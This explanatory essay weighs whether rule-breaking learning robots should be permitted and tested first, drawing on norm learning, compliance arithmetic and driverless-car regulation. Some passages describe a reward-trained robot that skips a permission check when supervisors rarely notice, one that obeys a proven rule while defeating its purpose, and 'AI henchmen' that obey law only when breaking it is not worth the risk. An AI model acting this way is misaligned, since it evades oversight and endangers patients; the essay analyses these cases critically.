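# Should learning robots that do not always follow their rules be permitted, and should they first be tested in controlled environments?

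## What it means for a learning robot not to follow its rules

A learning robot is a physical machine whose behaviour comes at least partly from data or experience, not only from a programmer's instructions. Its makers usually cannot promise that it will always meet every legal, safety, social or moral requirement. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to allow such robots at all, and whether to require makers to test them first where any damage would be small.

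*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses a robot that works as a nurse's assistant as its running example. The supervising nurse sends the robot to take Ms. Jones her medication, and a ward rule requires it to ask the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication. Such a robot might learn the job well and ask on nearly every round, but once in a while take the medication without asking. Nobody would have told it to do that, and no engineer could point to a line of code that specifies the omission. Usually no harm would follow, because the physician would have agreed anyway.

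### How a robot learns to skip a check

A robot can learn by imitation. For example, a nurse does the medicine round many times, or steers the robot through it, while the robot records its sensor readings at each moment and the nurse's next action. A learning algorithm then fits a function, called the policy, that maps sensor readings to actions. The robot takes whatever action the policy outputs, even in situations that no demonstration covered.

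The recordings can leave out steps that made an action acceptable. If the nurse phoned the physician from the corridor before taking pain medication, the recording shows only the nurse taking it without asking anyone, and the policy will copy that. Malle and colleagues note that the demonstrations a robot observes are limited and often opaque, and that people rarely state the norms behind them. Prohibitions are especially hard to learn from demonstrations because, on a ward where people follow the rules, the robot seldom sees anyone break one.

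Learning by reward is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each such step. The algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most total reward. An action's value depends only on the value of the resulting states, so a check that delays the delivery only reduces the total reward unless the designers include the check in the reward.

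An example with invented numbers shows how this leads the robot to skip the check occasionally. Suppose the robot loses 0.01 points for each second of delay and 5 points whenever a supervisor notices a skipped check. If supervisors notice one skipped check in ten, the robot loses 0.5 points on average by skipping. It loses less than that by asking if the physician answers within 50 seconds, and more if the physician takes longer. The robot therefore scores best by asking when the answer comes quickly and skipping when it does not, and to an observer it appears to mostly follow the rule.

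It matters a good deal whether the robot has stopped learning. The makers of a locked robot stop its learning before it goes into use, so the policy they tested is the one it follows on the ward. That policy may still be a bad one. If a locked robot has learned to skip the check when the physician is slow, it will keep doing so until someone replaces its software. Malle and colleagues want a robot that keeps learning in use. It would begin with a set of norms, refine them with human teachers, and continue updating them after deployment. Such a robot may unlearn the omission, but it may also acquire a new one that no tester saw. European Union law has begun to address this. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* explains that the regulation replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive covers "self-evolving behaviour" and requires manufacturers to assess risks over the machine's whole lifecycle,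 including its intended evolution.

### What counts as a rule

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community (i) demand this of each other to some degree and (ii) in fact do it. They write it as a tuple,

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context, A the action, D_f the direction and strength of the demand, and P its prevalence, meaning how far people actually comply. Strength can run from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for a mere permission to +1 for the strictest requirement. In the medicine case, S is the hospital staff, C is picking up pain medication, A is asking the chief physician, D_f is presumably close to +1, and P is whatever share of the staff really does ask. The demand is what separates a norm from a habit. Plenty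 of people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of one another, whereas they do demand that others queue for it.

Which rules apply depends heavily on the setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a restaurant, and had them type what people are supposed to do or not allowed to do there. They took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 requirements, 70 appeared for only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The method probably overstates the effect, because a norm that ranked eleventh for another scene was counted as absent from it, and people may not bother to type rules that hold everywhere. Still, a robot that mistakes one room for another will likely apply the wrong rules, even if it has learned the rules for each room well.

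The prevalence element of the tuple requires only that enough people comply, so a norm under this definition can survive a fair number of violations. Anyone who wants a robot to comply every time is therefore holding it to a higher standard than the community meets. That may be reasonable, but it needs a separate argument. The definition is also too narrow for law, because a statute binds even where hardly anyone obeys it. So "rule" has to cover any legal, safety, social or moral requirement that the robot is meant to meet, as distinct from an order, which is an instruction that a user gives on the spot.

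Rules also differ in whose behaviour they govern. Leenes and Lucivero (2015), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, distinguish regulation meant to influence human behaviour from regulation of robots' behaviour. The first kind includes a manufacturer's duty to assess a machine's risks. An example of the second is "Do not interrupt a mourning family", a rule that they expect hospital robots to follow and that a designer has to build into the machine.

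Several legal writers put the weight on the people. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, hold that regulation targets those who design, build or work with robots, at least until robots acquire a legal capacity to act, though they grant that it reaches the robots indirectly through design. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in an essay from Brooklyn Law School, likewise directs his four new laws of robotics at the people who build the machines. Hedlund and Persson, in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, explore what safety would gain if humans had to obey the laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov built into his fictional robots. A draft report of the European Parliament had a blunter reason for addressing Asimov's laws to designers, producers and operators: nobody can convert them into machine code. (Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* quotes the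 passage and finds it insightful and wrong-headed at once.)

A robot can meet its legal requirements while breaking its built-in rules, or the reverse. A manufacturer can carry out every assessment the law requires and still sell a robot that sometimes skips a check its built-in rules require. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* describes how Californian police stopped a self-driving Google car that was doing 24 miles an hour in a 35 zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 for safety. The car obeyed that cap but, in the view of the police, broke the state's rule against impeding traffic. A claim that a robot "follows its rules 100 percent of the time" therefore means little unless it specifies which rules.

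Following a rule also differs from merely behaving in accordance with it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) reserves "norm compliance" for an agent that knows that the community observes and demands the norm, and that tries to follow it for that reason. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* gives an iron that switches itself off after a while as the simplest example of machine morality. The iron behaves in accordance with a safety rule but does not follow it in this sense. Much learned behaviour is probably closer to the iron's. For example, a robot may have asked permission in every training round only because the physician always stood beside the drug cupboard and the demonstrations began with a greeting.

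The difference between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it does not matter for counting violations. Prakken argues that the primary problem is to get legally acceptable behaviour out of the machine, and that a log file may be enough to explain that behaviour in court. The compliance rate, which is how often the robot meets a rule when that rule applies, measures only accordance. But the difference matters when the physician moves to another office, because the accidental accordance stops and last month's rate no longer describes the robot.

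### Error, good reason and refusal

People use "non-compliance" for three quite different events, and the nurse's assistant can produce each of them.

The skipped check is an error violation, meaning a breach that nobody intended and no reason supports. Malle and colleagues list the mistakes they expect from a robot in training, any of which would cause it to skip the check. The robot may misread the context and treat the morphine as an ordinary delivery. Its set of norms for that context may lack the rule about permission, or may include it with the wrong strength. Efficiency is also a norm in their scheme, so if it has a strength of 0.3 and the robot has learned a strength of 0.2 for asking permission, the robot will put speed first.

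If the same robot is in a patient's room, where the rule is to be quiet, and sounds an alarm because the patient has stopped breathing, it commits a justified violation, a breach for a reason that outweighs the rule in that case. Malle and colleagues think people may come to expect this of robots, and give the example of a lie that saves a life. Prakken gives the example of a driver who safely runs a red light to get a wounded person to hospital. Dutch law sets the traffic rule aside in that case, under a general principle that allows a breach where it is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, so the driver acts lawfully. People also tolerate some breaches that remain illegal, such as keeping pace with a queue of cars that are all slightly over the speed limit. Prakken concludes that the behaviour of such machines is "rule-guided" and not "rule-governed".

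Finally, a hurried nurse orders the robot to fetch the morphine without asking anyone, and the robot refuses, meaning that it deliberately does not carry out the order. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* describes a robot with a general rule that permits it to refuse any instruction that could cause harm. The robot on the ward is following a standing rule when it refuses the nurse's order.

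An argument about one of these cases often does not apply to another. "People break rules for good reasons too" is a fair defence of the alarm, but not of the skipped check. "A machine that hands out drugs must never make mistakes" is an argument against the skipped check, but it is no reason to forbid the alarm. Showing that robots should be able to refuse harmful orders also does not establish how many errors to tolerate.

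The compliance rate does not show whether a robot broke a rule for a good reason or by mistake. A robot that stays silent while a patient suffocates scores better on the rule about quiet than one that calls for help. But the same kind of weighing that leads a robot to call for help also leads it to skip a check when a norm has the wrong strength. A robot that sounds the alarm because a patient snores has also weighed one norm against another, and it has committed an error violation. Anyone who wants robots to break rules for good reasons has to accept some error violations or show how to prevent them.

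### What "100 percent" means

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and follows its rules in 99.99% of them, with each decision independent of the others. It would break its rules an average of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 time a day. The chance of a day with no violations would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The table shows the same calculations for other compliance rates.

| Compliance per decision | Average violations per day | Chance of a day without violations | Chance of a year without violations |
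|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% | practically nil |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37% | practically nil |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 99% | 2.6% |
| 99.99999% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 69% |

These figures are for one robot. A thousand robots at 99.9999 percent would together make ten million decisions a day and commit about ten violations. At any compliance rate below 100 percent, the chance of a clean record shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. A claim of 100 percent is therefore different in kind from a claim of 99.99 percent, and no finite run of good behaviour can establish it. Establishing it would take a proof, under stated assumptions, that the robot will never break the rule. A weaker guarantee would prove only that the probability of a breach stays below a stated figure. Whether engineers can supply either guarantee for a learned policy is a separate, technical question.

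The average of one violation a day holds whether or not violations are independent, but the 37% assumes that they are, and that assumption is weak. A locked robot that meets the same confusing situation again will tend to repeat its mistake, and so will every copy of it. If the violations came a hundred at a time on one day in a hundred, the average would still be one a day, but 99% of days would have no violations, and a tester who watched for a week would most likely see none.

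A compliance rate also depends on which decisions are counted. If 50 of the robot's 10,000 daily decisions involve pain medication, and its one daily violation is always among those 50, its maker can truthfully advertise 99.99% compliance per decision, even though the robot follows the pain medication rule, the one patients care about, only 98% of the time.

### The question in two steps

The first step is whether to permit a learning robot that will sometimes break a rule. If the answer is yes, the second is what testing it must pass beforehand. Four positions compete:

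- Guaranteed compliance only: nobody may put a learning robot into use without a guarantee that it will keep its rules.
- Better than people: a learning robot may go into use once it breaks the rules less often than the people who would otherwise do the work.
- Justified rule-breaking: a robot should be able to break a rule or refuse an order when there is good enough reason, so perfect compliance is the wrong target.
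- Confinement until tested: a learning robot should stay in a controlled environment, a place or simulation that limits the people, tasks and possible harms and keeps them under observation, until it has shown how it behaves.

Confinement mainly addresses the second step, so someone who holds either of the two previous positions can also support it. In *Even Angels Need the Rules*, Pagallo connects the unpredictability of robots with how they learn, by trial and error, what makes their behaviour good or bad. Advocates of confinement want those errors to happen where they can hurt few people.

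## The case for permitting only robots whose compliance is guaranteed

Under the strictest of the four positions, the robot nurse's assistant would be kept off the ward until its maker can prove that it will never take pain medication without permission, even if it has behaved well for a year. Supporters of this position argue that a rare fault in a machine is more dangerous than an equally rare fault in a person, so they need not think that robots are worse than nurses on average.

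### A fault in one copy is a fault in every copy

Suppose a group of hospitals has 1,000 nurses on duty at night, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a certain dangerous mistake on any given night. On average, one nurse a night makes it. If their mistakes are independent, ten or more will make it on the same night only about once in nine million nights.

Now suppose the hospitals use 1,000 locked robots with identical software and the same 0.1% error rate, but the error depends on something they all encounter on the same night, such as a new label on the morphine. The average is still one mistake a night, but on 999 nights out of 1,000 no robot makes the mistake, and on the other night all of them do. For n machines that each fail with probability p, the variance in the number of failures is np(1 − p) if they fail independently and n²p(1 − p) if they all fail together. Here the variances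 are about 1 and 999. The hospitals can treat one overdose in a night, but a thousand would exhaust their staff and antidotes, so the total harm is greater even though the average number of mistakes is the same.

In a 2016 essay on law-abiding robots for the Oxford Martin School, Anders Sandberg reported that insurers were already concerned about the correlated risks of driverless cars. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, treats copying as a possible advantage, since engineers might copy one robot's moral expertise into another. Copying would also spread faults, but it would spread repairs too. A maker that finds a labelling fault in its 1,000 robots can correct them all overnight, and it can try each new version on ten robots before the other 990 get it. The risk of shared faults is therefore a strong reason to stagger releases and a weaker reason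 to demand proof of compliance. It also applies less to robots that are still learning, because their behaviour diverges with experience unless the maker pools what they learn.

### Nobody can deter the machine

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, observe that moral emotions and laws enforced by police and courts restrain people from harming each other. For example, a patient can plead with a nurse, and a nurse who skips a check risks losing their licence. These need not restrain an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The same is true of a much simpler robot on a ward.

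O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, develop the point for AI agents, meaning software that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it is not worth the risk. A robot that learned from rewards to skip the check whenever the physician is slow treats its rule in much the same way. If its designers raise the penalty for skipping, it will skip less often, but it will still skip whenever waiting would lose it more reward. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that agents be designed to refuse illegal actions. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who distinguishes punishing people afterwards from designing the environment so that the wrong act is difficult, as with speed bumps.

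The argument is strongest for violations that bring the robot some reward. It is weaker for mistakes, because a nurse who misreads a label was not weighing the punishment either. Penalties also still affect the robot's designer, manufacturer or owner. Kuipers grants that only they currently care if society shuts a robot out, but he thinks this should be enough to hold robots to the standard. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that liability is sometimes a weak safeguard, especially in government work, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

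### Rules work because others can rely on them

Kuipers argues that a society gains when its members cooperate, and that cooperation requires trust. Trusting someone means accepting that they could hurt you because you expect that they won't. Social norms encourage the behaviour that makes this expectation reasonable. If people could drive anywhere on the road, everyone would have to go slowly and crashes would still be frequent. When nearly everyone keeps to the right, they can all drive faster and more safely. Kuipers adds that some rules, such as those against killing, stealing and driving on the wrong side, have to hold across the whole society so that people can count on strangers. Robots that take part in society must therefore follow its norms and earn people's trust.

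A physician can leave the drug cupboard unwatched if she knows that the ward's robot always asks permission before opening it. If the robot asks only 98% of the time, she cannot predict on which rounds it will fail to ask, so she has to check every round. The hospital then loses much of the benefit of buying the robot.

Checking the robot is worthwhile only when a check costs less than the expected loss from not checking. If a check costs c, a violation has probability p, and a violation that nobody catches causes an average loss of L, the robot's user can stop checking once p falls below c/L. For example, if a check takes €2 of her time and an uncaught violation costs €2,000 on average (both figures are invented), she can stop once the robot breaks its rules in fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

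Reliance therefore requires a violation rate that is known and low, but not necessarily zero. Kuipers himself writes only that people trust "the vast majority" of others not to kill or rob them. But the acceptable rate falls as the possible loss grows. For a possible loss of €20 million, it is one in ten million, which is far too low for ordinary testing to confirm. When a rule guards against losses that large, a proof may be the only thing that would let people stop checking whether the robot complies.

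### Some harms cannot be undone

If the robot takes a permitted drug without asking, the physician can approve it afterwards and the maker can correct the software, but nobody can undo a fatal dose. Learning from mistakes and paying compensation are adequate only when the people involved survive and money can make up for the loss.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this argument to the most extreme case, the risk of human extinction. They ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. World output in 2023 was about $105 trillion. They would first secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. When the stakes are that high, it is hard to object to paying much more for certainty.

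A hospital robot is different, because keeping it off the ward can also lead to deaths if it would have made fewer fatal mistakes than the nurses. Those deaths are just as irreversible as any the robot would cause. The argument is strongest where the machine creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, or where one failure could do unlimited damage.

### Who asks for a guarantee, and of what

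In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello made the most literal proposal for guaranteed compliance. People would choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic, a formal language for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The robot could then perform only those actions it could prove permissible under the code, and would do nothing if it found no proof.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found that even simple contradictions between rules and situations made guarantees hard to achieve. This could happen on a hospital ward if one rule requires the robot to relieve severe pain at once, another forbids it to touch morphine without permission, and the physician is not answering. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasons from both rules could prove any action permissible.

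Tegmark and Omohundro argue that anyone who needs to be sure of an AI's behaviour should run only versions that provably obey. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since even the largest computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a capable and hostile AI may well find it. But a maker usually knows only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists. And a way of failing does harm on the ward only if the robot happens to trigger it or a thief who wants the morphine seeks it out.

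They also compare their proposal to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a medicine. But the agency relies on clinical trials and approves many drugs with known side effects, so the comparison is a better argument for testing than for proof.

Taken strictly, Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would exclude most learning robots as engineers now build them. They accept neural networks for discovering knowledge and algorithms, but expect that powerful systems in use will generally run conventional, verified code. They would still, however, let an AI that nobody understands recommend actions, provided that it supplies a safety proof for each and trusted hardware checks the proof. A drug cupboard could work similarly, opening only when it has the physician's signed permission. The robot's behaviour might be as unpredictable as before,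 but it could not get at the morphine without that permission.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask for less than perfect obedience to every law. They care most that AI agents follow central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), and they are open to letting an agent sometimes take an action that it judges may be illegal. They think their case is strongest where agents replace government officials. Anyone who wants to use an agent there would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law, but a demonstration can fall well short of a mathematical proof. They set robotics aside as a separate field, so applying their argument to robots extends it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars, without claiming a consensus.

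The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and the ICRC counts it as unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. The ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on targets, duration and area of use, and a requirement for human supervision. The ban on unpredictable weapons would almost certainly cover a weapon that is still learning, but it might not cover one whose learning has been locked, because "sufficiently" is a lower standard than proof.

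Governments have been discussing such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their group of experts has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. The experts decide by consensus, so a few states can block a ban.

### A test that allows no failures

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) applies a strict rule to robots that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to make decisions. If a model fails a single safety test, the paper considers any robot that runs on it unsafe until developers find and correct the cause. It compares this to aircraft development, where engineers stop when a critical part fails an early test. Passing the tests would not establish that a robot is safe.

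They applied the rule to four chatbots available in December 2023. Each received a description of a robot with arms, speech and an accurate text account of what its cameras see, followed by a list of tasks. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful, and four of those were also impossible, such as sorting criminals from other visitors at the door of a building. The chatbots had to say how difficult each task was and, in one of the two versions of the test, whether it was acceptable. All four failed on every criterion.

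| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible (both versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All four chatbots accepted an instruction to take away people's mobility aids. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected a task called "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph the shower room every 15 minutes. They evidently recognised the name of the offence better than a description of the act. This is a serious weakness in a robot, because few people who want to misuse it will name the crime.

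Another experiment, by Azeem and colleagues, tested two models for discrimination. They gave each model an unfinished sentence about a robot's choice and measured the probability it assigned to each possible ending, a method that robot designers use to select actions. GPT-3.5 gave blind and paralysed people a low trust rating as workmates. When choosing someone to cook dinner, it nearly always preferred a person without a disability over a person with one, whatever the disability.

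These results show that a maker cannot assume a language model will keep a robot within the rules, but not how often a robot would break them. No robot moved, the safety test ran only once for each version, and developers have since replaced all of these models. The column on feasible harmful tasks is also open to dispute. Azeem and colleagues treat a rating of "feasible" as a form of approval, but a chatbot that calls poisoning feasible may be correct without approving of it.

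A zero-failure rule also needs agreement on what counts as a failure. In one task devised by researchers, the robot carries a photograph to someone and says that everything will be safe if that person puts $200 in its hand. The researchers intend this as blackmail, but concede that in an art gallery it could be an ordinary sale.

### Obeying the rule and defeating its purpose

Sandberg objects to the whole approach because he thinks Asimov's stories show that a machine can follow rigid rules and still do something nobody wanted. He considers this especially likely with agents that learn, reason and interact with the real world.

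Defenders of guarantees can answer that Asimov only wrote rules into his robots, whereas they demand a proof of what the robot will do. This answer holds for the forbidden act, which the robot cannot commit if the proof and its assumptions are correct. But the robot can still defeat the rule's purpose. A robot that provably never takes pain medication without permission, but earns rewards for fast deliveries, might learn to request the whole night's permissions at the end of the physician's shift, when she is tired and approves everything. Or it might leave the patients who need morphine until last. The proof would hold in both cases, because it rules out only particular acts. Sandberg is right about the predictability of everything else the robot does.

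He thinks designers can build robots whose plans provably respect certain principles if they give up methods that nobody can verify, such as deep neural networks, and that giving these up may be entirely acceptable for most uses. But he wants principles for deciding when to accept a useful robot that nobody can verify, whereas a strict supporter of guarantees would never accept one. Others doubt that such proofs can be obtained at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a real general AI with provable safety would need infeasible amounts of computation.

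### Nurses and drivers come without proofs

Hospitals cannot prove that a nurse will always ask for permission, nor can licensing offices prove that a driver will never run a red light. If robots should be excluded because their compliance can't be proven, it seems that nurses and drivers should be excluded too.

One reply is that society has other ways of controlling people. Nurses have consciences and careers to protect, their mistakes are less likely than robots' to happen at the same time, and their colleagues know from long experience what mistakes tired people make. Sandberg notes that people have far less intuition for how AI behaves than for how even animals behave. These differences are a reason to ask for more evidence about a robot, but not a reason to require proof. The gap in experience will also shrink as people work alongside robots.

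O'Keefe and colleagues offer a better reply, which is that people design AI agents and can therefore design them to refuse. The law already shapes corporations, which are also artificial actors, in ways that it does not shape human beings. It grants them charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors who deliberately make it do so breach their own duties. Yet no registrar asks a new company to prove that it will never break the law. The comparison therefore supports a duty to build robots that tend to comply, but not a requirement to guarantee that they will.

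The objection therefore succeeds against a blanket requirement that compliance be guaranteed. A hospital that rejects a robot because its compliance is unproven will give the work to a nurse whose compliance is also unproven, so it needs some reason to think that patients will be better off with the nurse.

### All rules, or a few grave ones

Guaranteeing that a robot follows every rule would be undesirable even if engineers could do it. Kuipers points out that rules in practice always have exceptions and unintended consequences. For example, a robot proven to always be quiet in a patient's room could not sound an alarm even when one was justified.

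The case for guaranteed compliance is much stronger when it covers only a short list of rules. A rule belongs on the list if breaking it would do such grave and permanent harm that no feasible test could confirm a tolerable rate of breaches, and if there is hardly ever a good reason to break it. People must also be able to state the rule precisely enough to prove that the robot keeps it. A maximum dose that the robot may never exceed probably qualifies. The rule about asking the physician is less suitable, since she may be unreachable while a patient is in agony.

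A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, one of the posts that introduced the idea of law-following AI, doubts that any such list of laws is needed, because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. That is true only if the AI has learned those preferences correctly, and people want a guarantee because it may not have.

Some of the most important rules are hard to specify precisely. The laws of war, for example, forbid attacks whose harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military advantage. But according to Nallur, no known software for constraining armed robots could judge whether a response is proportionate. Nobody can prove that a robot will follow a rule without first specifying the rule, so a supporter of guarantees has to conclude that states should forbid these weapons, much as the ICRC concludes about unpredictable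 ones.

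## The case for permitting robots that break rules less often than people do

If a hospital bans an imperfect robot, nurses do the work, and they make mistakes too. Suppose nurses forget to ask permission on 3 of every 100 rounds with pain medication, and the robot forgets on 1 (both figures are invented). Banning the robot would then lead to 20 more violations per 1,000 rounds, and to more deaths if some of those doses are fatal. Supporters of the comparative position would therefore let the hospital use the robot.

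The calculation assumes that the robot only does work that people would otherwise have done. A driverless car might crash 10% less often per mile but be so convenient that people travel 12% further. Crashes would then rise by about 1%, since 0.9 × 1.12 is about 1.01. The calculation also treats every violation as equally serious. If the robot's one lapse in 100 always involves a patient who had morphine an hour earlier, it may do more harm than the nurses' three lapses in 100. Most people who make the comparison therefore count injuries or deaths instead of violations. Fewer violations do not always mean fewer injuries, since a car that never speeds could still hit more cyclists than a driver who sometimes does.

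### What waiting could cost

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, estimated how many people would die if governments waited for nearly perfect driverless cars. They compared policies that let the cars onto American roads once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars are introduced, adopted and improved. The model added up road deaths over time in each scenario.

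The permissive policy led to fewer deaths in almost every scenario. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, releasing the cars when they are 10% better could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting led to fewer deaths over the longer period. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

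Nobody has measured any of this, but rough arithmetic shows which assumption matters most. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, who said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads in 2015. At that rate, about 1.06 million people would die in 30 years. If cars that were 10% safer drove every mile from the first day and never improved, they would prevent about 106,000 of those deaths. Unless traffic grows enormously, saving several hundred thousand lives would depend mainly on later improvement. The case for early release therefore depends on the cars improving faster once they are on the road.

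Releasing the cars could plausibly speed up their improvement, because a large fleet meets rare situations that a small one misses. But makers might get much of the same experience from test cars with a safety driver, and a maker that can already sell its cars has less reason to improve them. A terrible crash early on could also lead a government to ban the cars for years. If release barely speeds up improvement, it may still save lives, but far fewer.

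Kalra and Groves also chose a task in which people cause tens of thousands of deaths every year, including their own. In tasks where people rarely hurt anyone, waiting for a better robot does little harm.

### Laws that already accept imperfect cars

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that the state may license automated cars only if they promise less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". If they do, technically unavoidable risks are no reason to keep them off the road, and introducing them may even be an ethical duty. The commission would likewise allow cars that keep learning in use, to the extent that they make traffic safer and provided they meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle.

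Taken strictly, the comparison would also justify banning people from driving once robots drive better. But the commission held that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify forcing people to use automated cars, because safety does not always come before freedom.

Its rules are recommendations, but a 2022 federal regulation makes the comparison binding. The regulation, as reproduced on Verkehrslexikon, a German reference site for traffic law, requires test cases that can show that the car is safer than vehicles with human drivers. The clause does not specify how much safer the car must be or which human drivers it should be compared with. German law is less tolerant of rule-breaking than of residual risk. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains that a driverless car must be able to obey traffic rules unaided, and to stop in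 the safest available place if it would otherwise break them. These cars may operate only in areas approved by the authorities, and few were in use by May 2026.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows for violations more explicitly. It counts a car as travelling legally if the risk of a traffic infraction is "acceptably low", so Parliament expected that approved cars would sometimes break the rules. The Act's section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to draw up principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without the cars. A car that is safer per mile would still fail the second aim if it led to so much extra travel that injuries rose overall.

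The principles are still a draft, which the government published for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for secondary legislation. The draft sets the minimum standard at that of a careful and competent driver and includes no numerical target, because the government argues that British trials are too small to show with statistical confidence whether a car has met such a target. Examiners would instead look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government believes that cars that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That is less certain for a learned policy than for a person. An examiner who sees a learner driver handle one roundabout well can assume that she will manage the next,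 but a robot may fail there because the road markings have faded.

A United Nations regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), uses nearly the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". The British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

The European Union's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles, as adopted, required that the driving system be free of unreasonable risk compared with manually driven vehicles in similar service. The assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios, according to the European Commission. The EU also capped registrations, at 1,500 per vehicle type per year according to Europalov, which limited how many cars a mistaken approval could put on the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules. The change took effect on 24 March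 2026 and removed the cap for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Cars that park themselves in a prepared garage can do much less damage than cars in city traffic, so it makes sense to start with them.

### A better average with more injured pedestrians

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a better average can hide new victims and reckless acts. An invented example shows how the victims can change. Suppose that people and robots drive the same distance in the same city, with these results:

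| Injured | With human drivers | With robots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 | +100% |
| Everyone else | 80 | 50 | −37.5% |
| Total | 100 | 90 | −10% |

The robots pass any test based only on the total. If everyone in the city walked and drove in the same proportions, each person's overall risk would fall by 10%, and nobody would have much reason to object. But children and people who can't afford a car mostly walk, so their risk roughly doubles while people in cars become safer.

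The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thinks that programming cars to minimise the number of victims can be justifiable if this reduces the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone. By this standard, the problem with the robots in the table is that they do not reduce everyone's risk equally. The commission also holds that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating them.

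If Koopman's objection ruled out any robot that injured someone whom a human driver would have missed, it would rule out even a robot that made each person in the city safer. Such a robot would still cause some of these injuries, just as an airbag occasionally kills a person who would have survived without it. The objection makes more sense when it concerns groups whose risk predictably rises.

Supporters of the comparison can answer by setting a limit for each group. They might permit the robots only if total injuries fall and no more than 20 pedestrians are hurt. This would protect pedestrians, but if the only alternative is human drivers, rejecting the robots in the table means ten more injuries. Anyone who accepts that can no longer argue for always choosing the option with the fewest total injuries.

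They also have to choose the groups. Injuries vary from year to year, so if robots were exactly as safe as people for each of ten groups, about five groups would appear to do worse with robots in any given year. Smaller groups, such as wheelchair users at night, might have too few injuries for anyone to tell whether robots were less safe than people.

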